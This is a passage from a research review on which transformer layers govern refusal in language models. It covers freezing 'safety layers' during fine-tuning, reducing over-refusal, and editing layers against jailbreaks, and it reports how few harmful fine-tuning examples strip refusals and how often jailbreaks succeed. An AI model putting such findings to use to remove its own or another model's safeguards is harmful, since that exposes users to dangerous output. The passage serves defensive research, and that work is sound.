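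Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer, can make the decision much later in the text. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026) generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts and then up to five answers from each chain. In all four models, answers that shared a chain varied less in compliance than answers that shared only the prompt, so the outcome was not always settled before the reasoning began. In a distilled Llama model, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00.

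Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed one refusal direction from tokens at the end of the prompt and another from tokens in the chain of thought. Removing either direction increased compliance with harmful requests, though less reliably than in ordinary chat models and with more damage to general ability. Choosing a layer using tokens at the end of the prompt may therefore not account for refusal or compliance that is determined, or reversed, during the chain of thought.

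### Disagreements that remain

Many of the differences come from the measurements.

| Model | Measurement | Layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Refusals of harmless prompts after scaling weights (Li and colleagues) | 6–14 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Probe accuracy near 99% (He and colleagues) | From about 10 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | Direct push towards "Sorry" (He and colleagues) | From about 20 |
| Llama and Qwen pairs | First MLP block chosen for copying (Zong and colleagues) | 8–11 |
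| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Refusal restored by patching a damaged model (Lee and colleagues) | From 15 |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | Compliance after removing harmful-content features (Khindkar and Povarova) | 20 and 31, not 9 |

The results for the Llama models are compatible with a single account, in which the distinction between harmful and harmless requests is available by about layer 10, layers around that depth help turn it into a tendency to refuse, and later layers turn that tendency into words. Lee and colleagues' result at layer 15 also fits, because a patch there carries over the results of all the layers below it. However, no study has traced the whole sequence in one model, and the exact layers differ between versions of Llama.

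Zong and colleagues used the same method on both pairs of models, so the measurement can't explain why the results differ. In the Llama pair, nearly all the refusals that half a network could restore came from the first half. In the RealSafe pair, the second half did at least as well as the first on every test set, and on the 100 new prompts it restored 44 refusals to the first half's 24. The RealSafe models are reasoning models, so copied weights can also affect refusal by changing the chain of thought, which might give later layers more influence. This is a guess, because the pairs also differ in architecture and safety training.

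Two definitions of safety layers can also pick out different layers in the same model. In their work on layer-specific editing, Wei Zhao and colleagues identify safety layers by removing layers and measuring the loss of safety. Li and colleagues, who scale layers instead, report that this method finds entirely different layers in Llama-2-chat from the ones they found. Removing a layer tests whether the model can refuse without it, while scaling tests whether strengthening the layer produces more refusals. Both results can therefore be accurate, but they can't both identify the one set of layers on which the model's safety depends.

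The largest disagreement is about how concentrated refusal is. Li and colleagues say that only a small fraction of layers matters for safety. Scaling a band of layers in an aligned model can't establish this, because every other layer refusal needs is still in place. In Zong and colleagues' Llama pair, even the entire first half of the network restored only 18, 2 and 10 refusals out of 30, so a band of seven or nine layers within that half is unlikely to contain everything refusal needs in that model. Copying layers 6 to 12 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct into its pretrained version and counting refusals would test Li and colleagues' claim on one of their own models.

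## Freezing layers to preserve refusal during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. Li and colleagues try to prevent this by freezing what they call safety layers while the rest of the model trains. The defence assumes that safety can be protected at those layers. It has given encouraging results when models are fine-tuned on harmless data, but poor results on entirely harmful data.

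### Masking the gradient

Li and colleagues call the method safely partial-parameter fine-tuning, or SPPFT. Ordinary training computes a gradient g(l) for the weights W(l) of each layer, which shows how to change them to reduce the training loss. SPPFT multiplies that gradient by a mask:

W(l) ← W(l) − η · k(l) · g(l)

Here η is the step size, and k(l) is 0 for the safety layers and 1 for all others. In Llama-2-7b-chat, the mask freezes layers 6 to 14 and leaves the other 23 trainable.

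Fine-tuning can still change the state that layers 0 to 5 pass to layer 6 and the way layers 15 to 31 process layer 14's output. SPPFT works only if both stay close enough to the original.

Li and colleagues have in mind people who download an open model and want to adapt it without damaging its safety, and companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The researchers assume that a hostile customer doesn't know where the safety layers are, and that a moderation filter removes openly harmful examples before training.

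### Results on harmless data

Li and colleagues fine-tuned their four chat models on three datasets with no harmful content. One contained ordinary instructions, and another contained harmless questions with answers that open by agreeing to help. The last combined ordinary instructions with questions that contain a trigger phrase and have agreeable answers. The table shows the average increase in the harmful rate across the four models, in percentage points. The harmful rate is the share of 520 harmful questions that a model is willing to answer.

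| Training data | All weights trained | Safety neurons frozen | Safety layers frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions | 25.5 | 25.3 | 3.5 |
| Agreeable answers | 58.0 | 56.2 | 2.8 |
| Trigger phrase | 57.7 | 56.3 | 4.2 |

The middle column shows the results of freezing individual neurons that Boyi Wei and colleagues had identified as critical to safety. This gave almost no protection, even though the proportion of frozen weights was the same as in SPPFT. Freezing the safety layers kept the harmful rate low, and the models did about as well as fully fine-tuned ones on the new task and on general knowledge.

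Li and colleagues also froze the layers on either side of the band. The harmful rates below are percentages for the data with agreeable answers, with the number of frozen layers in brackets.

| Model | None frozen | Safety layers | All layers below | All layers above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 6.2 (7) | 65.8 (6) | 33.7 (19) |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 58.9 | 6.7 (9) | 71.0 (6) | 50.6 (17) |
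| Gemma-2b | 54.0 | 6.3 (6) | 57.9 (6) | 44.4 (6) |
| Phi-3-mini | 87.7 | 3.3 (5) | 65.6 (11) | 58.7 (16) |

The number of frozen layers can't explain the result. In Gemma-2b, all three freezes cover six layers, and in Phi-3, the freezes below and above the band cover more layers than the band but protect much less. Li and colleagues give only one figure per condition, but gaps of 27 points or more are unlikely to come from chance differences between training runs. This is good evidence that the position of the frozen layers matters when the training data are harmless.

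### Results with harmful examples in the data

Li and colleagues also tested SPPFT with harmful examples, although Lee and colleagues describe the published tests as using only ordinary or backdoor data. Li and colleagues added 50, 100 or 200 harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary ones and compared SPPFT with Lisa, a defence that alternates between training on the customer's task and on safety data. The table shows the harmful rate in per cent.

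| Model and method | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, all weights trained | 26.0 | 53.7 | 93.5 |
| Llama-2, Lisa | 20.7 | 41.4 | 80.3 |
| Llama-2, SPPFT | 7.9 | 25.6 | 68.3 |
| Phi-3, all weights trained | 59.4 | 90.7 | 98.8 |
| Phi-3, Lisa | 41.9 | 61.3 | 87.4 |
| Phi-3, SPPFT | 8.1 | 23.3 | 78.8 |

SPPFT did better than Lisa in every case, but its benefit shrank as the harmful share of the fine-tuning data grew. In Llama-2, it prevented 70% of the harmful answers that full fine-tuning produced at the lowest share and 27% at the highest. In Phi-3, the figure fell from 86% to 20%. At the highest share, Llama-2 still answered 68% of harmful questions and Phi-3 answered 79%, so neither model was safe.

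Freezing the safety layers also lowered harmful rates after preference training that rewarded harmful answers, from 27–42% to 11–16% across the four models. However, Li and colleagues didn't use harmful data to repeat their comparison with freezing other layers, so these results don't show that it still mattered which layers were frozen.

### Freezing up to the transition depth

Lee and colleagues made that comparison in six aligned models from four families. To choose which layers to freeze, they patched states from each intact model into its damaged version and found the transition depth, the shallowest layer where patching restores at least half of the recoverable refusal. After training on 100 harmful examples, the average relative transition depth ranged from 0.47 in Tulu-3-8B, a Llama-based model, to 0.81 in Yi-1.5-9B.

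The transition depth also depends on the amount of harmful training. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it averaged 0.38 after five harmful examples and 0.53 after a hundred. In all six models, it was greater after a hundred examples than after the smallest number that caused damage. A defender who measured it after a small attack could therefore freeze too few layers to cover the damage from a larger one.

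Lee and colleagues froze every layer from 0 up to roughly the transition depth and trained the rest on 100 harmful examples, with no ordinary data. As a control, they froze the same number of layers at the top of the network instead. Before training, the models refused 91–100% of the test requests. The table shows the range of refusal rates after training, across three runs.

| Model | Frozen layers | No freeze | Freeze | Matched control |
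|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0–17 of 32 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0–15 of 32 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.00–0.03 | 0.01–0.04 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0–16 of 32 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.06–0.07 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0–20 of 40 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0–31 of 48 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02–0.07 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0–39 of 48 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 |

The freeze preserved essentially no refusal in any model, although it covered at least half the network each time.

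Unlike SPPFT, these runs used adapters, small matrices added to the original weights, and froze every layer below a boundary instead of a band in the middle. To check the first difference, Lee and colleagues masked the gradients of layers 0 to 17 during full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B, and refusal was again 0.00–0.01. To check the second, they froze Li and colleagues' published bands in the four original models.

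| Model | Published band | Refusal, published band frozen | Refusal, equal number frozen higher up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6–12 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 6–14 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Gemma-2b | 6–11 | 0.12–0.19 | 0.04–0.15 |
| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.00–0.03 |

Only Gemma-2b showed a possible advantage for the published band, but the control did better in one of its three runs. So the position of the frozen layers made no clear difference when fine-tuning with a hundred harmful examples, although it had mattered a great deal on harmless data.

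The two studies can be compared more closely on Llama-2 and Phi-3, where both froze the same bands of layers and used 100 harmful examples in one condition. Li and colleagues report that the models answered about a quarter of harmful questions, whereas Lee and colleagues found that they refused almost none. The teams scored answers differently, but Lee and colleagues' fine-tuning also did more damage. With no layers frozen, their Llama-2 refused at most 13% of harmful questions, while Li and colleagues' version answered 54%. The 1,000 ordinary examples in Li and colleagues' data may have diluted the harmful ones, and other training settings differed too. SPPFT's better results therefore come partly from being tested against less damaging fine-tuning.

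### Damage at a different depth

Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of Llama-3.1-8B during fine-tuning, then patched the damaged model to see where refusal now failed. They repeated this with five different boundaries between frozen and trainable layers.

| Frozen layers | Transition depth in three runs |
|---|---|
| None | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–5 | 15, 15, 15 |
| 0–11 | 18, 15, 18 |
| 0–17 | 28, 27, 27 |
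| 0–23 | 29, 30, at least 29 |
| 0–27 | 30, at least 30, above 30 |

The transition had to move up to at least layer 18, because the frozen layers are identical in the intact and damaged models, so a patch at layer 17 or below replaces a state with itself. But it moved much further, to layer 27 or 28, and patches at layers 18, 21 and 24 restored almost nothing.

Patching in the other direction supported the same conclusion. When Lee and colleagues copied the damaged model's state into the intact model at layer 28, refusal fell from 0.93–0.95 to 0.00. Copying in a state from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left refusal at 0.78–0.85. The damaged state therefore contained something that stopped refusal, beyond the general disturbance fine-tuning causes.

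The evidence for a large move is weaker in the other five models. In Tulu-3-8B, the transition moved from layer 15 to layer 17, one above the lowest layer possible after the freeze. In OLMo-2-7B, it moved from layers 15–18 to layer 18, also one above the minimum. The transition moved further in Qwen2.5-14B, ending four to nine layers above the boundary. These results show that damage can arise above a frozen region, but it appeared far above one only in Llama.

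The trainable layers changed more to compensate for the frozen ones. As Lee and colleagues froze more of Llama, the total size of the weight change fell to 0.55 times its original value, while the average change per trainable matrix rose to 1.57 times its original value.

This helps explain why a successful patch didn't identify a good place to freeze. In the first damaged model, the upper layers had changed too, but an intact state at layer 15 was enough to restore refusal, so those changes could not prevent refusal on their own. With the lower layers frozen, training produced upper-layer changes that prevented refusal without any damage below them. The transition depth describes the damage from one training run, and another run can damage refusal in different layers.

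Freezing every layer except the last worked in two of six models. OLMo-2-7B kept refusal at 0.66–0.73 and OLMo-2-13B at 0.90–0.96, but the other four ended between 0.00 and 0.13. Freezing only a middle band of layers has a further weakness, because the bottom layers can still train. When only the bottom four layers were trainable, refusal fell to 0.32 or less in all six models.

### Where freezing helps

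The results differ when the fine-tuning data contains few harmful examples. Lee and colleagues tested freezing layers with numbers of harmful examples that were small but still enough to remove most refusals from an unprotected model.

| Model | Harmful examples | No freeze | Freeze | Matched control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.00–0.05 | 0.91–0.96 | 0.16–0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 25 | 0.10–0.18 | 0.95–0.98 | 0.30–0.50 |
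| Tulu-3-8B | 25 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.21–0.52 | 0.01–0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 25 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.33–0.60 | 0.26–0.35 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 10 | 0.05–0.13 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.80–0.87 |

Freezing layers kept refusal near its original level in Llama and OLMo-2-7B, and the controls show that the position of the frozen layers mattered in both models. In Yi, freezing either end of the network worked about equally well. Lee and colleagues could not test OLMo-2-13B this way because fine-tuning on five or ten examples didn't remove its refusals even without freezing. In Llama, freezing preserved refusal with ten examples but not with twenty-five.

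A company that fine-tunes models for customers is more likely to get a few harmful examples among many harmless ones. Lee and colleagues simulated this by fine-tuning Llama on 100 examples, of which 5, 15 or 35 were harmful.

| Harmful examples out of 100 | Refusal, no freeze | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.00–0.10 | 0.74–0.92 | 0.02–0.06 |
| 15 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.08–0.14 | 0.00–0.02 |
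| 35 | 0.00–0.02 | 0.00–0.04 | 0.00–0.02 |

At 5%, the frozen model kept most of its refusals and refused none of the harmless test prompts. It still learned the customer's task, with its prediction error on new answers falling from 1.94 before training to 1.52–1.56, compared with 1.44–1.53 without freezing. Freezing therefore helps against accidental contamination, but it can't protect against a customer who chooses how much harmful data to include.

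It is unclear whether the limit depends on the number of harmful examples or on their share. In Lee and colleagues' runs, five harmful examples did about as much damage alone as when mixed with 95 harmless ones, which suggests that the number matters more. But Li and colleagues' Llama-2 withstood 50 harmful examples among 1,000 ordinary ones. The two studies used different models, frozen layers and training settings, so a provider would have to measure a safe limit on its own model.

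Freezing also had some benefit that refusal rates don't measure. Llama Guard rated the models with frozen layers less harmful than the unprotected ones in all six cases, even after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples.

| Model | Unsafe, no freeze | Unsafe, freeze | Unsafe, matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94–0.98 | 0.89–0.92 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Tulu-3-8B | 0.89–0.94 | 0.53–0.74 | 0.89–0.92 |
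| OLMo-2-7B | 0.84–0.94 | 0.49–0.72 | 0.84–0.88 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.89–0.95 | 0.23–0.63 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.92–0.98 | 0.65–0.84 | 0.77–0.89 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.87–0.96 | 0.70–0.86 | 0.92–0.97 |

The controls show little of this drop except in Qwen. Across the six models, the share of answers that contained no refusal phrase but were safe rose from 7% to 30%. Two thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. When asked for a program to steal data from a company, for example, the frozen Llama repeated the request and added that it was illegal and unethical. Even so, most of the frozen models gave mostly unsafe answers.

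Refusal phrases can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen coding model on harmful data and measured how likely it was to begin each answer with a refusal. The probability was at least 0.9 for 32 requests, but on 22 of those the model began to refuse and then produced harmful content. Lee and colleagues look for a refusal phrase only in the first 400 characters, so they could miss such a reversal. Tests of models fine-tuned with frozen layers should therefore count refusals and also score the complete answer for harm.

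### Whether alignment creates the recognition of harm

Li and colleagues justify freezing partly by arguing that alignment creates the safety layers' ability to recognize harmful requests. But results from Lee and colleagues contradict that claim. Probes they trained on base models separated harmful from harmless prompts almost as well as probes trained on aligned models.

The aligned models' small lead also did not appear suddenly at a particular depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference in AUROC was 0.043 at layer 9, 0.029 at layer 14, 0.035 at layer 19 and 0.027 at layer 24. If alignment had created the recognition in a band of middle layers, the lead should have been small before the band and much larger after it. However, four depths are too few to rule out a smaller local effect, and the shallowest is already within the bands that Li and colleagues found in related models.

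Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) reported earlier evidence for this in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*. They trained simple classifiers to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones using the hidden states of base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Accuracy exceeded 95% after the first few layers in both kinds of model. The harmful prompts came from public test sets and the harmless ones from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so differences in wording may account for much of this accuracy. The classifiers' near-chance accuracy on the last token's embedding doesn't rule this out, because that embedding holds almost no information about the rest of the prompt. Lee and colleagues' result is more convincing because they controlled for wording.

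Zhou and colleagues propose that models learn to distinguish harmful from harmless prompts during pretraining, and that alignment connects this distinction to refusal. When they decoded the middle layers of chat models into words, harmful prompts tended to produce negative or apologetic words. Base models showed no such pattern. Models whose decoded words were more consistent across harmful prompts also tended to answer fewer of those prompts. But this correlation is based on only seven models and has exceptions. For example, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 was about as consistent as Llama-2-7b-chat, yet it complied with 48% of the harmful prompts and Llama with none.

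Harmful fine-tuning seems to break this connection but leave most of the model's ability to recognize harmful requests intact. After Tian and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 300 harmful examples, the models complied with 97–98% of the harmful requests in one test. Probes on the late layers still separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.97. They trained a new probe on each fine-tuned model, so this shows that the information was still available, but not that the model still represented it in the same way.

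Alignment may still reorganize weights in ways that a probe for harmful requests wouldn't detect. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) removed weights involved in producing harmful answers and measured the loss of general ability. Aligned models lost less ability for a given reduction in harmful answers than their pretrained versions did. This suggests that alignment separates the weights that produce harmful answers from those that support ordinary skills. The paper acknowledges that the effect of alignment is hard to distinguish from that of additional training in general. The result is about how models produce harmful text, so it isn't evidence that alignment creates the ability to recognize harmful requests.

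Freezing the layers that recognize harm, as SPPFT does, may therefore protect something that harmful training wasn't removing. Refusal also needs later layers to act on that recognition, and those layers remain trainable. The frozen layers may still contain part of the connection between recognition and refusal, which would explain why freezing them helps when the training data is harmless. They may also contain weights that work against refusal. *SLDR* (2026) notes that earlier methods for finding safety layers don't specify whether strengthening a layer makes refusals more or less common, and it measures this before choosing which layers to repair.

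Some newer defences constrain the model's outputs, or its internal states near the output, and leave the weights free to change. Tian and colleagues keep the probabilities for the first word of an answer close to the original model's, and also train on complete refusals to a few fixed requests. This lowered the rate of harmful answers by an average of 72 percentage points across their tests, compared with no defence. *Safety Anchor* (2026), as Tian and colleagues describe it, holds states near the output close to those of an aligned model. It reduced an average harmfulness score from 70.7 to 5.7, while Lisa reduced it only to 52.5. The paper attributes the failure of defences that constrain weights to redundancy among those weights, which is consistent with the damage in Llama moving above the frozen layers.

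## Training only the layers thought to matter

Some researchers train only the layers they have selected and leave the rest of the model unchanged, hoping to change its safety behaviour using little compute and with little damage to other abilities. This often works, but training different sets of layers can work about as well, so success is weak evidence about where the model originally computed the behaviour.

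### A window for reducing over-refusal

*Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOAL, a method meant to make chat models answer harmless requests that only look dangerous. It uses 500 training examples: 200 harmful requests with refusals, 200 ordinary requests with helpful answers, and 100 harmless but alarming requests with helpful answers. GOAL trains LoRA adapters, which add a small low-rank change to each weight matrix, in a single window of consecutive layers.

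To choose the window, Chen and colleagues measure a version of the similarity gap before training. At each layer they average the cosine similarity over pairs of two harmless prompts (NN), two harmful prompts (MM) and one of each (NM), and compute

g(l) = [s_NN(l) + s_MM(l)] / 2 − s_NM(l)

They fix the window's width w at about a third of the network and pick the window where the gap grows fastest on average. They use growth instead of the size of the gap because they want the layers where the separation emerges. The steps from layer to layer add up, so the rule reduces to

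average growth = [g(last layer) − g(first layer)] / (w − 1)

The score depends only on the two ends of the window. If the gap opens over five or six layers and is flat elsewhere, every window that contains those layers gets nearly the same score, so small fluctuations determine which one the rule picks. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the rule picks layers 12 to 22, whereas Li and colleagues' earlier search settled on layers 6 to 14.

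GOAL adds two steps to ordinary fine-tuning. The gradients of harmful examples concentrate in a few directions, and GOAL removes the ten strongest of these from the gradients of alarming but harmless examples, so that updates from those examples don't follow directions associated with refusal. It also adds a loss that pushes apart the final-layer states of harmful prompts and alarming but harmless ones, although GOAL updates only the layers in the window.

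The table shows the percentage of harmless requests that the models answered, averaged over five test sets. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same data and window.

| Model | Window | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | GOAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 12–22 of 32 | 61.9 | 85.5 | 90.9 |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 13–26 of 40 | 60.0 | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 15–23 of 28 | 71.7 | 76.0 | 85.7 |

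In the two Llama models, about four fifths of the improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning on the 500 examples. Safety changed little. On 516 harmful requests, unsafe answers rose from 1 to 7 in the smaller Llama, stayed at 1 in the larger one and fell from 13 to 6 in Gemma.

Chen and colleagues also applied GOAL to other layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Trained layers | Harmless requests answered (%) | Unsafe answers out of 516 |
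|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 1 |
| 1–11 | 81.3 | 4 |
| 12–22 | 90.9 | 7 |
| 23–32 | 76.6 | 9 |
| All 32 | 90.9 | 3 |
| 14–24 | 80.9 | – |
| 13 only | 73.6 | – |

Training only the chosen window reduced over-refusal as much as training the whole network, with about a third of the trainable weights. This supports training that window for efficiency, but it is weaker evidence that over-refusal is located there, because training the early window still achieved two thirds of the improvement and training the late window achieved half.

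The result for layers 14 to 24 is odd, because this window shares nine of its eleven layers with the chosen one, yet it did ten points worse and no better than layers 1 to 11, which share none. Layers 12 and 13 may be especially important, although training layer 13 alone achieved less than any of the windows. Chen and colleagues give only one figure per window, so the gap may also partly reflect chance differences between training runs. Repeating the three overlapping choices with several random seeds would help separate these explanations. All the windows also used the same training settings, and another window might do better with a different learning rate.

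The training method affects how many layers are enough. ACTOR, an earlier method that Chen and colleagues retrained on their data, updates a single layer to suppress the activation components that trigger refusal. It reached 88.4% on the same five tests, nearly fifteen points more than GOAL with layer 13 alone.

### Layer-specific editing

*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes LED, an earlier method that uses selected layers to resist jailbreaks. LED first removes runs of consecutive layers to find which removals make the model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The layers that appear most often in those removals are called "safety layers" (layers 4 to 6 in Llama-2-7B and 2 to 6 in Mistral-7B). The researchers also select layers 13 to 15, which the removals had not identified, to involve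 more of the network in the defence.

The second step finds later layers that favour a harmful answer. LED applies the output matrix to each layer's state during a successful jailbreak and computes

toxic score = score of the harmful answer's token / highest score of any token

A layer with an average above 0.5 becomes a target, and both models had targets at layers 29 to 31. In the third step, LED trains the selected early and middle layers until the states at the target layers decode to a refusal. Like GOAL, LED updates different layers from the ones it targets.

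In Mistral-7B, LED cut the success rates of five kinds of jailbreak from 85–100% to 8–13%, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 7.26 to 7.08. In Llama-2-7B, success rates fell from 2–43% to below 1%. These 2024 results cover two seven-billion-parameter models and the attacks of that time, so they don't establish how well LED would work against newer attacks.

Wei Zhao and colleagues also edited other layers of Mistral-7B. The table gives the average success rate of four of the attacks.

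| Edited layers | Attack success (%) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 7.26 |
| 4 | 21 | 6.94 |
| 13 | 25 | 7.13 |
| 26 | 87 | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 9 | 6.64 |
| 2–6 and 13–15 | 11 | 7.08 |
| 2–6 and 26–28 | 24 | 6.78 |

The researchers take this as confirmation that early layers are crucial. But editing layer 13, which is not one of the safety layers, worked nearly as well as editing layer 4 and reduced helpfulness less. Layer 26 may instead have done poorly because a change there passes through only a few layers before it reaches the targets. Editing layers 2 to 6 together with 26 to 28 also did slightly worse on average than editing layer 4 alone. Training may have used the late layers to fit its examples in a way that generalized less well to new attacks.

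When the researchers trained only the safety layers with ordinary LoRA on the same data, resistance improved substantially against only one of the attacks, so the choice of layers was not enough by itself. They suggest that LED works better because it trains several later layers to decode to refusals, whereas LoRA's loss depends only on the final output.

### Rankings of layers by importance

Other researchers rank layers by their importance to alignment in general, which includes following instructions and giving preferred answers. Shi, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Layer Significance in LLM Alignment*, first fine-tune a model until the loss stabilizes, then learn a mask over the weight changes:

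θ_masked(i) = θ₀(i) + γ(i) · Δθ(i)

θ₀(i) is an original weight matrix and Δθ(i) is its change during training. The change is kept if γ(i) is 1 and undone if γ(i) is 0. The method searches for the mask with the lowest loss, with a limit on how many changes it can keep. Shi and colleagues report that training only the top 10–30% of layers works about as well as training all of them, and that freezing the least important quarter can improve performance.

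Shi and colleagues use "layer" to mean a single weight matrix. Llama-2-7B has 224 of these in its 32 transformer layers, so the top 10–30% may be scattered throughout the network. When they counted the top 75% of matrices as important, the sets for three instruction datasets overlapped by nearly 90%. If overlap means the share of one set that also appears in the other, two random sets of that size would overlap by 75% on average, so the agreement is less striking than it sounds. The datasets were also for general instruction following, so the rankings may not apply to refusal.

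A ranking of layers is useful only if training the top-ranked ones works better than training the same number chosen arbitrarily. Random selections can be hard to beat. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2025) cites LISA, a method that freezes most layers at random during training and can match or exceed full fine-tuning.

Some comparisons favour the middle layers. In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025) train reasoning models to refuse harmful requests while trying to preserve their skill at mathematics, science and coding. In a 48-layer model, they found that updating 16 middle layers was often sufficient, while updating 16 early or late layers gave a worse trade-off between safety and reasoning. Early layers could rank lower on this trade-off even if training them is enough to produce refusal, because it might damage reasoning more. For fine-tuning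 in general, Zhao, Gong and colleagues report in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* that updating only middle layers beat standard LoRA by 10.2% in the best case.

Preference training has given a different result. *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models* (2025) trained only the bottom or only the top layers of base models to produce answers that people prefer. The table shows win rates, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B on two tests of general answer quality.

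| Trained layers | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Top one | 4.0 | 8.2 |
| Top three | 4.1 | 10.4 |
| Bottom one | 14.9 | 24.8 |
| Bottom three | 16.4 | 25.3 |

Training the bottom layer alone worked far better than training the top three. The comparison includes no middle layers, so it doesn't contradict the studies that favour them, but it shows that changes outside the middle can also be useful. A change to the bottom layer affects the input of every later layer, whereas the top layer can only adjust the final result.

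Activation patching between a base model and its tuned version gives another way to rank layers. *Alignment is Localized* did this for the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B with 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and found the largest effect in the middle layers. The paper then used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the effect from how far each layer's state differed between the two models. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient. This is weak evidence for a single decisive layer, because neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream. Their distances are therefore probably correlated, and LASSO tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the others. The coefficient was also negative (−0.18), so larger differences at layer 8 went with smaller gains. The study did not train layer 8 alone, so it doesn't establish whether that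 would match full training.

Layer rankings also vary with the model's architecture and the ranking criterion. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* ranks parameters by their expected effect on safety. Many of the top parameters were in the middle layers of ordinary models, but in mixture-of-experts models they were in late MLPs. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* looks for layers where the representation shifts sharply in a model that hasn't yet been fine-tuned, and finds that fine-tuning affects these layers most. Those shifts may predict which layers will change most when all layers are trained, but training only other layers might also succeed.

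*LLM-VA* (2026), another method for reducing over-refusal, scores each layer by

score(l) = C_a(l) · Acc_a(l) + C_b(l) · Acc_b(l)

Acc_a is the accuracy of a classifier that tells answers from refusals, and Acc_b is the accuracy of one that tells harmless from harmful requests. For each classifier, C is the dot product of its direction at layer l and its direction at the final layer. If the directions have equal lengths, C is largest at the final layer by definition, so this score tends to favour layers whose directions resemble the final one. Chen and colleagues' rule favours layers where a distinction is emerging, so the two methods could select different parts of the same model even though they have the same purpose.

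### Sufficient for installing a change

If training only layers 12 to 22 reduces over-refusal, changing those layers is sufficient to reduce it, but the cause could still lie elsewhere. Suppose layer 8 reacts too strongly to the word "kill" and writes a refusal signal into the residual stream. Training could make layer 20 cancel that signal when the rest of the request is harmless. The model would then answer correctly with layer 8 unchanged. Restoring layer 20's old weights would bring the over-refusal back, but this would show only which layer had learned to correct it.

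Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this kind of inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier study, they used probes to select the 16 heads whose outputs best separated true from false answers. The model's answers were more truthful and informative when they added a steering vector at those heads than when they added one at 16 random heads. The difference was highly significant and looked like good evidence that the selected heads were special.

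They then replaced the steering vectors with rank-one LoRA updates, restricted to the chosen heads and trained to make true answers more likely than false ones. With these better edits, the selected heads did about as well as an update across all the heads, but random heads often did just as well. The earlier difference had come from how the vectors were built, since a head with a poor probe also yields a noisy vector. Wang and Veitch also edited 24 randomly drawn heads one at a time. Five of these single-head edits matched the full update, and none of the five heads had high probe accuracy.

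This experiment concerns attention heads and truthfulness in an old model, so it doesn't prove that random bands of layers would work equally well for refusal, and in Chen and colleagues' comparison they didn't. It does show that an edit at one location can succeed completely even if the behaviour isn't confined to that location.

Factual knowledge provides a similar case at the level of layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) used an editing method called ROME to make GPT-J, a 28-layer model, state false facts. The average success score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last. Because the scores were so close, an engineer could not infer from a successful edit which layer had stored the original fact.

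Training can even make its changes in parts of a network that previously did very little. Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, classify neurons and input channels by the effect of removing them. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, removing the 14.8% they call redundant lowered average accuracy on general tasks from 58.3% to 55.5% and raised the success rate of harmful requests from 10.0% to 14.6%. They report that training only redundant units, about 20% of a pretrained model, can achieve alignment with little loss of other abilities. The pretrained model is unlikely to have done most of its relevant computation in these units.

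*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) copies the model's bottom layer, places the copy before the existing layers and trains it on preferences. It reports results comparable to full fine-tuning. Training the added layer is enough to install the change, even though the original model can't have computed anything there.

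## Choosing layers for defences against jailbreaks

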